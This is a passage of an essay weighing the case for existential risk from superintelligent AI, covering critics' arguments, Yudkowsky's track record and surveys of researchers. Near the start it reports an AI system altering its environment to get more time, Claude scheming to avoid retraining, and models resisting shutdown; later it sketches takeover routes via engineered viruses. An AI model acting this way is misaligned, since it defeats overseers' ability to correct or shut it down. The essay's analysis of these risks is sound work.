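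A better reply is that the theory does make some predictions about weaker systems. If instrumental convergence is real, we should see minor versions of it before a takeover. Harms says we already have. Sakana's automated research system, the AI Scientist, altered its own environment to give itself more time to work, and Anthropic's Claude schemed to avoid training that would have changed it. Bentham's Bulldog is less convinced. He says Google DeepMind traced similar behaviour in tests to confusion about what the models were supposed to do, and found that they stopped resisting shutdown when asked politely.

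Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if ordinary training produced catastrophically misaligned AI, current models should already have considered taking over the world in the reasoning they write out before answering, and they haven't. Harms replies that training doesn't reward such thoughts, and that current models aren't strategic enough to have them. He expects the first such thoughts to sound kind, with an AI reasoning that it needs to reach more people to help them all.

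This is a real prediction, but it is hard to check because a harmless AI might write the same sentence. Harms would have a stronger case if he described in advance what a safe system's reasoning would look like.

Optimists have a similar problem, because nobody has tested whether the good behaviour of today's models would carry over to a superintelligence trained in the same way. A shortage of tests is a reason to be unsure, so it is a poor argument for putting the risk at one in a million and a serious problem for MIRI's near-certainty. Harms says that MIRI's pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find any, and that nobody should become that confident from reading one short book. But someone who hasn't spent those years can't easily tell whether the researchers failed because the problem is nearly impossible or because they were looking in the wrong places.

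## Does it matter that many believers in AI risk hold other unusual beliefs?

Readers who can't check MIRI's reasoning themselves have to decide how far to trust the people who produced it. Many of the first people to argue that AI could kill everyone were transhumanists, who also hoped for immortality, uploading and a colonised galaxy. Critics who point this out draw different conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence.

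| Conclusion | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The belief in AI risk is false | A mistake in the argument, or facts about AI that contradict it |
| The believers are unreliable | A fair sample of their past forecasts, compared with other people's |
| The belief serves somebody's interests | Evidence of who gains from it, and of whether they would drop it if they stopped gaining |

Many believers in AI risk hold other unusual beliefs, which is a good reason to check their claims independently but doesn't show whether those claims are true. Similarly, if a roofer who wants your money says your roof is about to fall in, and he may have been wrong about your neighbour's roof last year, you have good reason to get a second opinion, but you don't yet know whether he is right about yours.

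### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski uses his story of the visitors in robes to defend rejecting an argument that you can't refute, and he explains why in *Superintelligence*. In his twenties he used to drive home through the Vermont forests listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and he would sometimes pull over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade. Later he found a similar confession by Scott Alexander, who as a young man had read one crackpot history after another and believed each until he noticed that they contradicted each other. Alexander called the lesson "epistemic learned helplessness". If bad arguments convince you as easily as good ones, you learn very little from being convinced.

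Matthew Gray replied for MIRI that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Before you hear someone's reasons, it helps to know that he looks like a crank, because cranks usually have bad reasons. Once you have heard the reasons, you can judge them directly, and his appearance adds little.

This works only for people who can judge the reasons. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gives an example in the discussion of his post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). If he had ten hours to form a view about some use of nanotechnology, he wouldn't try to learn the chemistry, and he wouldn't ignore the people who already knew it. For a reader who can't judge an argument herself, its source still matters after she has heard it.

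A reader who has learned to distrust persuasive arguments for AI risk also has to distrust Cegłowski's talk against it, which is funnier and more persuasive than most. Alexander, who described this kind of learned helplessness, later helped write the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, so he evidently doesn't think it is a reason to dismiss AI risk.

Gray also objected that outside-view tests reject true claims along with false ones. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully have said this. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly thought they could fly would have lost. Gray accepts that missing every "first" does little harm when experiments are easy to run, since we will soon learn that we were wrong, but with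 existential risks we may not get that chance.

Borlaug's example shows that the sceptic's rule can fail, but not how often. If 999 out of every 1,000 people who say they will transform the world are wrong, a rule that dismisses all of them is almost always right. The outside view is therefore a good reason to start out doubtful, but we can identify the exception only by examining what these people have to say.

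Critics also point to the many failed predictions of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that people often ignore real dangers, such as leaded petrol. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, answered that many predicted catastrophes never happened, from Malthus's overpopulation to the millennium bug. That's a fair answer for ordinary catastrophes, but the record is less useful for extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. We would see only failed predictions of extinction even if some of the past dangers had been serious.

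### The comparison with religion

Under the heading "Religion 2.0", Cegłowski says that believers in superintelligence have found a clever way around atheism. They don't have to believe in God first, because they imagine building something just like him. In his account, their AI is all-knowing and all-powerful, and is either benevolent or the Devil. He adds that they need money, have four routes to immortality, and feel that they must act now.

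The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already noted the resemblance to religion in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he described Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* as promising "the dreams of the ancient religions", including eternal life. Kurzweil presented AI, nanotechnology and uploading as parts of one future, so critics who treat them as a package are following one of that future's most famous enthusiasts.

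Fear of death could explain why some people believe a kind superintelligence will save them from dying, whether or not they have good evidence. It explains the belief that AI will kill everyone much less well because, as Shariatmadari points out, we have every incentive to disbelieve that. But even a frightening belief can be attractive if it offers people a heroic role. Cegłowski complains of "comic-book ethics", in which a few lone heroes save the world through technology, and some people might enjoy seeing themselves as one of them.

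But this is guesswork about motives, and most of the resemblances would fit well-founded beliefs too. Climate campaigners warn of catastrophe, call for urgent action and ask for donations, and we believe them because of temperature records and physics. Gray makes the same point about medicine, which promises to heal the sick, as religion does. We have to look at the arguments and the results to find out which of the two can heal them.

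The comparison to religion is also easy to make. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* likens the world of AI to "an arcane religion", but the devotees it describes have fallen in love with their chatbots. If both the people who adore AI and the people who fear it look religious, the resemblance doesn't help us decide which of them is right.

### TESCREAL

The most academic version of the argument from company is Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Timnit Gebru is an AI ethicist and Émile Torres is a philosopher. Their acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

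- transhumanism
- extropianism, which hopes to settle space and create new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which is nearly the same as extropianism
- rationalism, here meaning the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible by using evidence
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

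Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task) come from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also say that people in this race talk about "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, because researchers can work out how to make those systems safe.

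This is mainly an argument against the people who want to build AGI. If it's right, we should distrust their values, but we have no reason to think the AGI they build would be harmless. Gebru and Torres don't claim that everyone connected with these movements accepts all seven. According to Globaia's summary of their paper, they say that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

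Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they held the rest. Effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan agrees that the label describes a real set of shared assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very strange. But people with these assumptions reach opposite conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill us, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the best invention in history and that delay will cost lives. If the same assumptions can lead to either view, we can't show that one is false by pointing out that its believers hold them.

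The best evidence that the beliefs can be separated comes from Torres, one of the fiercest critics of transhumanism. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* is Torres's furious 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on the central claim of the core case, that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Torres doesn't expect superintelligence soon, but thinks nobody could ever control it and wants a permanent ban. Torres used to be a longtermist, according to Brennan, and may have picked up the claim then, but has since given up the rest.

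Torres objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have a hidden agenda. They warn of human extinction, but Torres says that they count our technologically altered descendants as human and wouldn't mind if those descendants replaced us. Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice all of humanity for godlike beings who cared about each other, if there were no other way, though he added that we don't face that choice. MIRI has also written that it would be tragic if nobody ever built smarter-than-human AI.

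"Hidden" seems too strong, since Torres is quoting public conversations and a published report. But someone who supports a ban because of the book might well want to know that its authors hope to lift the ban one day. Someone deciding who should control the future of AI would want to know it even more. Still, that hope doesn't affect whether a superintelligence built next year would kill us.

### Becker and his critics

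The science journalist Adam Becker makes a broader attack in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, he argues that dreams of living in space with superintelligent servants distract us from global warming, inequality and nuclear war. He also criticises the technology. When he asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain, it replied that the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai were visible too. Becker expects such mistakes to continue until AI understands how words relate to what they stand for.

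Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, accuses Becker of attacking weak versions of the concern. In one, superintelligence would require scientists to understand the human brain completely and copy it in detail, which would make something very like uploading a prerequisite for the danger. As Wood says, today's neural networks were built without either that understanding or a detailed copy. In another, AI must keep improving along a smooth exponential curve. Wood replies that progress can be uneven and still reach the point where AI helps to design better AI.

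Wood also objects that Becker sets aside what Bostrom and Elon Musk say about AI because Bostrom has made shocking remarks about race and intelligence and Musk thinks it will be fairly easy to make Mars habitable. Wood is an angry reader who has written his own book about the singularity, and he may not be giving Becker's best case. But his objection is sound if Becker is using these examples to show that AI is safe. They're more relevant to a reader who would otherwise take Musk's word about AI. Musk's optimism about Mars is some evidence that he misjudges difficult engineering, whereas Bostrom's remarks are mainly a reason to question his judgement about people.

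The behaviour of believers tells us even less about whether the argument is right. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the centre of a cryptocurrency collapse, and an activist called Ziz, whose group is accused of several murders. Any movement with enough members will include some who do terrible things. Gray says that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on whether they liked the temperament of Leó Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb.

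Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, is much friendlier to Becker, but says that Becker doesn't consider these visions of the future inherently stupid. Farrell compares them to the Calvinists' fear of damnation, which the sociologist Max Weber thought had helped create modern capitalism. Perhaps the hope of eternal life similarly helped attract funding for the first powerful language models. If so, an odd belief helped produce a real technology, and we'd have to deal with its dangers even if everyone stopped believing in eternal life.

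Farrell also thinks that talk of runaway AI helps the companies, because it lets them claim to be protecting us from a worse future. Becker's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Atlantic was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", as Karpf reports in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. The suspicion is reasonable when the warnings come from company bosses, because they can also advertise how powerful the product is. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*.

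It's harder to see what Yudkowsky gains, since he wants to shut these companies down. Torres mentions that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement savings because it expects superintelligence so soon, which would be strange if its staff were only pretending to believe that. Sincere people can still be useful idiots. But if their warnings help the companies sell AI, that's a reason to regulate the companies, and the warnings may still be true.

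### Nanotechnology by 2010

Yudkowsky's failed forecasts are better evidence against him than his hopes for the future. Torres lists several. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected the singularity in 2021, and soon changed this to 2025. He later thought his own small team would build a superintelligence, probably in about 2008 or 2010. He also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, a prediction Shariatmadari also reports.

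The last of these is slightly unfair. Garfinkel quotes the original essay, which Yudkowsky finished in 1999 when he was about twenty. Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, but he allowed for repeated wars and recoveries before humanity either died out or built a superintelligence. A mailing-list thread from January 1999 also quotes him calling nanotechnology "a wild card that could stay unplayed".

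Yudkowsky's forecast was still bad, and so was his reasoning. He remembered a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, and its trend would have reached the scale of atoms in about 2035. He disregarded it because it was older than the microscope IBM used to arrange xenon atoms into letters. By early 2001 he was writing that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. He had mistaken laboratory demonstrations for a sign that factories were close, but a quarter of a century later the Ottawa researchers are still placing carbon atoms two at a time.

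At that stage, Yudkowsky's belief in nanotechnology made him want to speed up AI development. In *Major Technologies*, another post from January 1999, he wrote that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI", through an open-source project he intended to oversee. Garfinkel believes fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky still thinks nanotechnology is possible, but he now wants to stop AI development. So even for him, believing in nanotechnology didn't determine his view of AI.

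How much should the failed forecast lower our trust in his warning about AI? We can treat the warning as evidence and use Bayes' rule:

odds after the warning = odds before it × L

Here L is how many times more likely he is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose you start with a 5% chance of disaster, or odds of 1 to 19, and think L is 5. After his warning, the odds are 5 to 19, or about 21%. Then you learn about the nanotechnology forecast, decide that he tends to see doom in any new technology, and lower L to 1.5. Your estimate drops to about 7%. If you decide that he would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, L is 1 and your estimate is 5% again.

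These figures are invented, but they show that if you stop trusting Yudkowsky, your estimate should fall no further than what it would have been without him. It should drop below 5% only if you think he was more likely to warn of false dangers than real ones. A reader should therefore change her estimate a lot if she got it entirely from him, but hardly at all if she relied on other people's arguments.

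People disagree about how far L should fall. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked bad predictions and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. It would include protein folding, where Yudkowsky was right that AI could do more than people told him. One defender compared the 1999 essay to the silly things people write at school. Garfinkel replied that hardly anyone that age decides a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, founds an organisation to prevent it and spends years working there. Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and says he made some of his early mistakes because he hadn't yet learned to attach probabilities to his predictions.

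A commenter under Garfinkel's reflections argued that original thinkers will inevitably have mixed track records, since most people with clean records have never predicted anything important. In this view, we should listen to Yudkowsky about which dangers deserve attention, even if his probabilities are too high. Garfinkel answered that his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%. I think both are right. Yudkowsky's failed forecasts do little to weaken the claim that AI could be dangerous, but they seriously weaken the case for his near-certainty.

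The damage also depends on which part of the AI case we're considering. In 1999 Yudkowsky badly underestimated how long it takes to turn a scientific discovery into working machinery. He may have done so again in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, when he suggested that an AI with nanotechnology could multiply economic output by 10^20 in not much more than a week. The earlier mistake is a good reason to discount that suggestion heavily. The mistake is much less relevant to whether developers can give an AI the goals they intend, which depends on how neural networks learn. Garfinkel himself thinks that misaligned AI may deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

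### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

The unusual beliefs of people who worry about AI would be a stronger argument against the risk if only transhumanists worried about it. Even in 2017, Gray could answer this argument with a list of ten well-known AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, many revered researchers signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. Russell, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among them.

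Hinton and Bengio did much of the work that made today's neural networks possible. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio leads an international team of experts that reports on AI safety. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. His example of instrumental convergence in *Human Compatible* (2019) doesn't depend on uploading or nanofactories. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

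These researchers didn't all reach their views independently of the transhumanists. Farrell describes how effective altruists built the field of AI safety and spread its ideas well beyond their own community, so Hinton or Bengio may have first met a version of the argument that came from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But they could still judge it for themselves, as a mathematician can check a proof without having discovered it. Garfinkel even sees an advantage in people who came to the idea late, because someone who doubted a theory and then changed their mind has shown at least a little open-mindedness, whereas its inventor may be too attached to it.

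Their support is also limited as evidence, because knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on whether AI could run a power station without us, or on how governments would respond to a near miss. Other eminent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, think the fear of extinction is misplaced. Readers who want to judge the case by who believes it therefore have to find out how AI researchers in general see the risk, instead of choosing between Kurzweil and Hinton.

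## What is the mainstream position on superintelligence?

"The mainstream view" of superintelligence can mean the usual view among people who worry about AI risk or the usual view among AI researchers in general. Confusing the two may lead a critic to think that refuting Yudkowsky refutes everyone who worries about AI, or a proponent to cite a survey of AI researchers in a way that suggests most of them agree with Yudkowsky.

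### What worried people agree on

Cegłowski treated Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the standard statement of the case for existential risk from AI. Gray, replying for MIRI, accepted Cegłowski's outline of that case with minor corrections. By 2025 it was less obvious which statement was standard, and Barnett and colleagues chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard argument.

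Both books use nanotechnology to show how an AI might win, so people who learn about AI risk from the best-known books or their critics are likely to come across it early. By contrast, Carlsmith's 2021 report mentions grey goo only in a footnote.

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, Collier argues that MIRI is a poor guide to what the rest of the field thinks. She is worried about superintelligent AI herself. She says most people who work on AI safety expect AI to match or exceed human intelligence fairly soon if progress continues, and think it would have a real chance of taking over the world. They also widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to do so, but are much more divided about whether a takeover would kill everyone.

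Most AI safety researchers disagree with MIRI about the intelligence explosion, which Collier calls probably the most controversial premise among people who take the danger seriously. In MIRI's older writing, a single AI improves itself so quickly that it can soon defeat all of humanity. These researchers expect AI to change more gradually, so that what they learn from today's systems will still be useful later. Even *AI 2027*, which Collier considers fairly extreme, describes several competing AIs that become more dangerous over a period of years.

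This affects what people want governments to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands to train a leading model. Someone who expects to learn from smaller failures has much less reason to support such a strict limit.

Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. She disagrees. His near-certainty of disaster does seem to depend on one, but the danger itself doesn't seem to, since a gradual rise in ability could still end in disaster. Another reviewer of the book, who also thinks the risk is unacceptably high, makes a similar distinction. He thinks an AI that went from human level to godlike power within days would almost certainly be able to conquer us, but one that took a decade just to become clearly smarter than any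 human probably wouldn't, partly because people would have other AIs to defend them.

Collier doesn't include nanotechnology in what she says the field agrees on. She mentions that the book's takeover story includes molecular machines "with the strength of diamond", which she calls a Yudkowsky classic.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, advised people to avoid "sci-fi" baggage when discussing powerful AI. He wrote that the few people who discussed radical AI futures often did so in a tone that brought to mind uploaded minds and space exploration, which made others take them less seriously.

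Amodei was complaining about the tone and didn't say the technologies were impossible. Later in the essay he wrote that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably too difficult to achieve in the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He did think AI might double the human lifespan in that time. Critics who laugh at immortality would probably laugh at this too, so he had dropped only some of the claims they find ridiculous.

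Dario Amodei described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. This led to an online argument about whether he believes in superintelligence. The person who started it thought he probably doesn't. They took believing in superintelligence to mean thinking that intelligence far above the human level would bring much more power over the world, and that someone could build it. A commenter replied that a country of geniuses is obviously a superintelligence, and that Amodei expects it to solve problems more slowly than others expect. The first person answered that Amodei's geniuses achieve much less than a real superintelligence would.

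By Bostrom's definition, Amodei's system is at least close to a superintelligence, so part of this argument is about what the word means. But another participant identified a real disagreement about how quickly the world could change, however intelligent the AI was. Amodei thinks that experiments, missing data and human institutions would slow even geniuses down. titotal gave similar reasons for doubting that AI could build a nanofactory within a few years. If they're right, even an extremely intelligent AI might take a long time to build nanomachines.

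Amodei is cautious about science fiction, but he still puts the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25%, far above Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review claiming that experts don't see superintelligence as a threat. He had complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers, so he organised his own.

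AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 a professional association for AI researchers sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, members honoured for long records of important work. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

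Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. He had taken "more than 25 years" to mean "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that people who gave this answer weren't worried. Russell had given that answer himself and was very worried. They said that by the same reasoning, we should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change more than 25 years away.

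Müller and Bostrom carried out a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked about harm, and they report it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, an online copy of a much older paper). According to Dafoe and Russell, the survey included the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

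Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's mistake, but their own figure was weaker than it sounded because it combined existential catastrophe with outcomes that were merely bad. A researcher who expected AI to cause mass unemployment and nothing worse could have been counted in the worried majority. Dafoe and Russell also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Three quarters of his respondents did expect it someday, but they could have done so without thinking it inevitable.

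Etzioni replied in November, apologising for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump and repeating that people should base claims about AI risk on data. He also had a better objection to the core case than his survey. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A very intelligent program might do nothing until someone asked it a question. This is a fair point about intelligence in general, but it is less reassuring now that companies sell AI agents that answer emails and negotiate contracts with little supervision.

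Neither side needed to discuss nanotechnology or uploading. They also disagreed less about dates than Etzioni's article suggested. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), which treated the threat as real, had predicted human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. It argued for starting safety work early on the grounds that learning how to make such AI safe would take decades.

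### What AI researchers say now

The best evidence about AI researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the survey in detail. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. It got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

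AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was about 18%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of this question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

It also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2042 in the latest one. The year 2042 was more than 25 years away in 2016, so the answer most of Etzioni's fellows gave may turn out to be right, even though researchers in 2024 thought human-level AI was only about 18 years away.

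These figures don't mean that most researchers expect disaster, and researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

Other surveys give different impressions, mostly because people asked different questions of different groups.

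- **Main worries.** Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result. You can think there is a 10% chance of a fatal car crash at some point in your life and still say that your main worry is the rent.
- **Catastrophes that aren't existential.** In June 2026, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study of 272 experts, who considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody did more to prevent it. But the study counted anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost. The study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that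 the estimates covered only five years and that the experts needed experience of AI risk or governance, so they weren't typical AI researchers.
- **Superintelligence itself.** Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Only 12.7% thought superintelligence would take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5% of Etzioni's fellows ten years earlier, and 5.9% thought it already existed. The sample is small and the definition is slightly looser than Bostrom's, but the difference is very large.

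Playtech also says that 30.4% of the Cybernews sample found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half of the sample expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These views are compatible, since a researcher can think AI will probably turn out well and still see a major risk that it won't.

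The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts for forecasts. In June 2026 it reported that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to be better than nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job. According to Portfolio, these experts generally expect faster progress than the public does, but much slower progress than the leaders of the big AI companies.

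Opinion about the pace of development may also have moved since 2024. Nearly four in ten of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. We can't treat these figures as a trend, because the respondents and their choices differed between the surveys. But the figures make it harder to describe concern about powerful AI as a fringe view.

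A researcher could answer any of these survey questions without having an opinion about nanotechnology or uploading. So the surveys are not evidence that nanotechnology is feasible, and a proof that nanofactories are impossible might not change the answers much.

### How far to trust the numbers

AI Impacts' surveys have a low response rate, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to open an email about it. A commenter made this complaint about the 2023 survey in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion, although she acknowledged that the researchers had taken steps to reduce the problem. In the most extreme case, if the roughly 90% of people who didn't reply in 2024 would all have put the risk at zero, the average for everyone invited would be about 1.8% and the median would be zero. Nobody has good reason to believe anything so extreme, but we can't learn from the survey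 what those people think.

The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less than they used to. The survey understates concern if those researchers are more worried than academics, and overstates it if they are more confident that they can control what they build.

A more basic problem is that the answers don't fit together. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042. For every *occupation*, it was 2098. A job consists of tasks, so it's hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer, and AI Impacts doesn't fully understand the gap either. If a small change in wording can move a forecast by half a century, the difference between a median risk estimate of 8% and one of 12% doesn't matter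 much.

Training neural networks also gives people little practice at predicting unprecedented disasters. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but there are no past AI takeovers to check predictions against.

The answers may not be very independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Kauk warns that the models probably repeat what they learned in training, including the results of expert polls, so their answers should not count as 241 more opinions. Human experts have the same problem to a lesser extent. If a thousand researchers have read that the usual estimate is 10%, many may repeat it without working out their own.

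Experts disagree enormously about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". Mechanize, the company that Barnett and colleagues founded, sponsored his post, but the point is sound. Non-experts can usually rely on an expert consensus, but there isn't one on this question.

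A commenter on Hanania's post replied that people should respond to a 2% chance of extinction much as they would to a 17% chance, by trying very hard to reduce it. That seems right if reducing the risk requires little sacrifice. If it means giving up decades of medical progress, the difference between 2% and 17% could determine whether reducing the risk is worthwhile. Another commenter pointed out that some optimistic experts may be assuming that governments will regulate AI. Their low estimates would then be a poor argument against regulation, since the risk would be higher without it.

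Expert opinion is good evidence that the core case isn't obviously silly. If the case depended on a mistake that any competent programmer could spot, half of the researchers who replied wouldn't have given at least a 10% chance of something so terrible. But expert opinion is poor evidence for any particular probability, and it can't settle whether AI will have goals we didn't intend.

### Warnings from inside the companies

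In September 2026, the most alarming claims about AI came from people who build it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely believe their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

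Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the median in the AI Impacts survey, even though 10% appears in both. He was estimating the chance of extinction within a decade, while the survey's main question set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

We can't tell from a few statements how common such views are inside the companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. Palisade says the interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, many of the interviewees worked on safety, and people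 with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

When reporters asked how AI could kill everyone, the answers were mostly about biology. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI employee, imagined an AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI might design its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that making a virus is like assembling Lego without instructions. He said the temperature, sequence and surroundings all matter, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing.

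Like Moriarty's doubts about diamond, Xing's objection is about how much can go wrong in a laboratory. But viruses already exist and copy themselves, so an AI that used one wouldn't have to invent a new kind of machinery. This makes the biological story easier to believe than the nanofactory story, though a virus wouldn't keep the AI's power stations running.

### Statements and an old idea

In 2023, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio also signed a statement that went further, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

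Neither text mentions nanotechnology or uploading. But people sign short statements for different reasons. Someone could support a ban on superintelligence because she expects it to kill us, or because she expects it to take her job. A list of signatories also doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, is more cautious. Its many contributors discuss the possibility that AI systems could permanently escape human control, and acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. Governments supported the report to get a shared summary of the evidence, which makes it a better guide to the range of respectable opinion than any petition.

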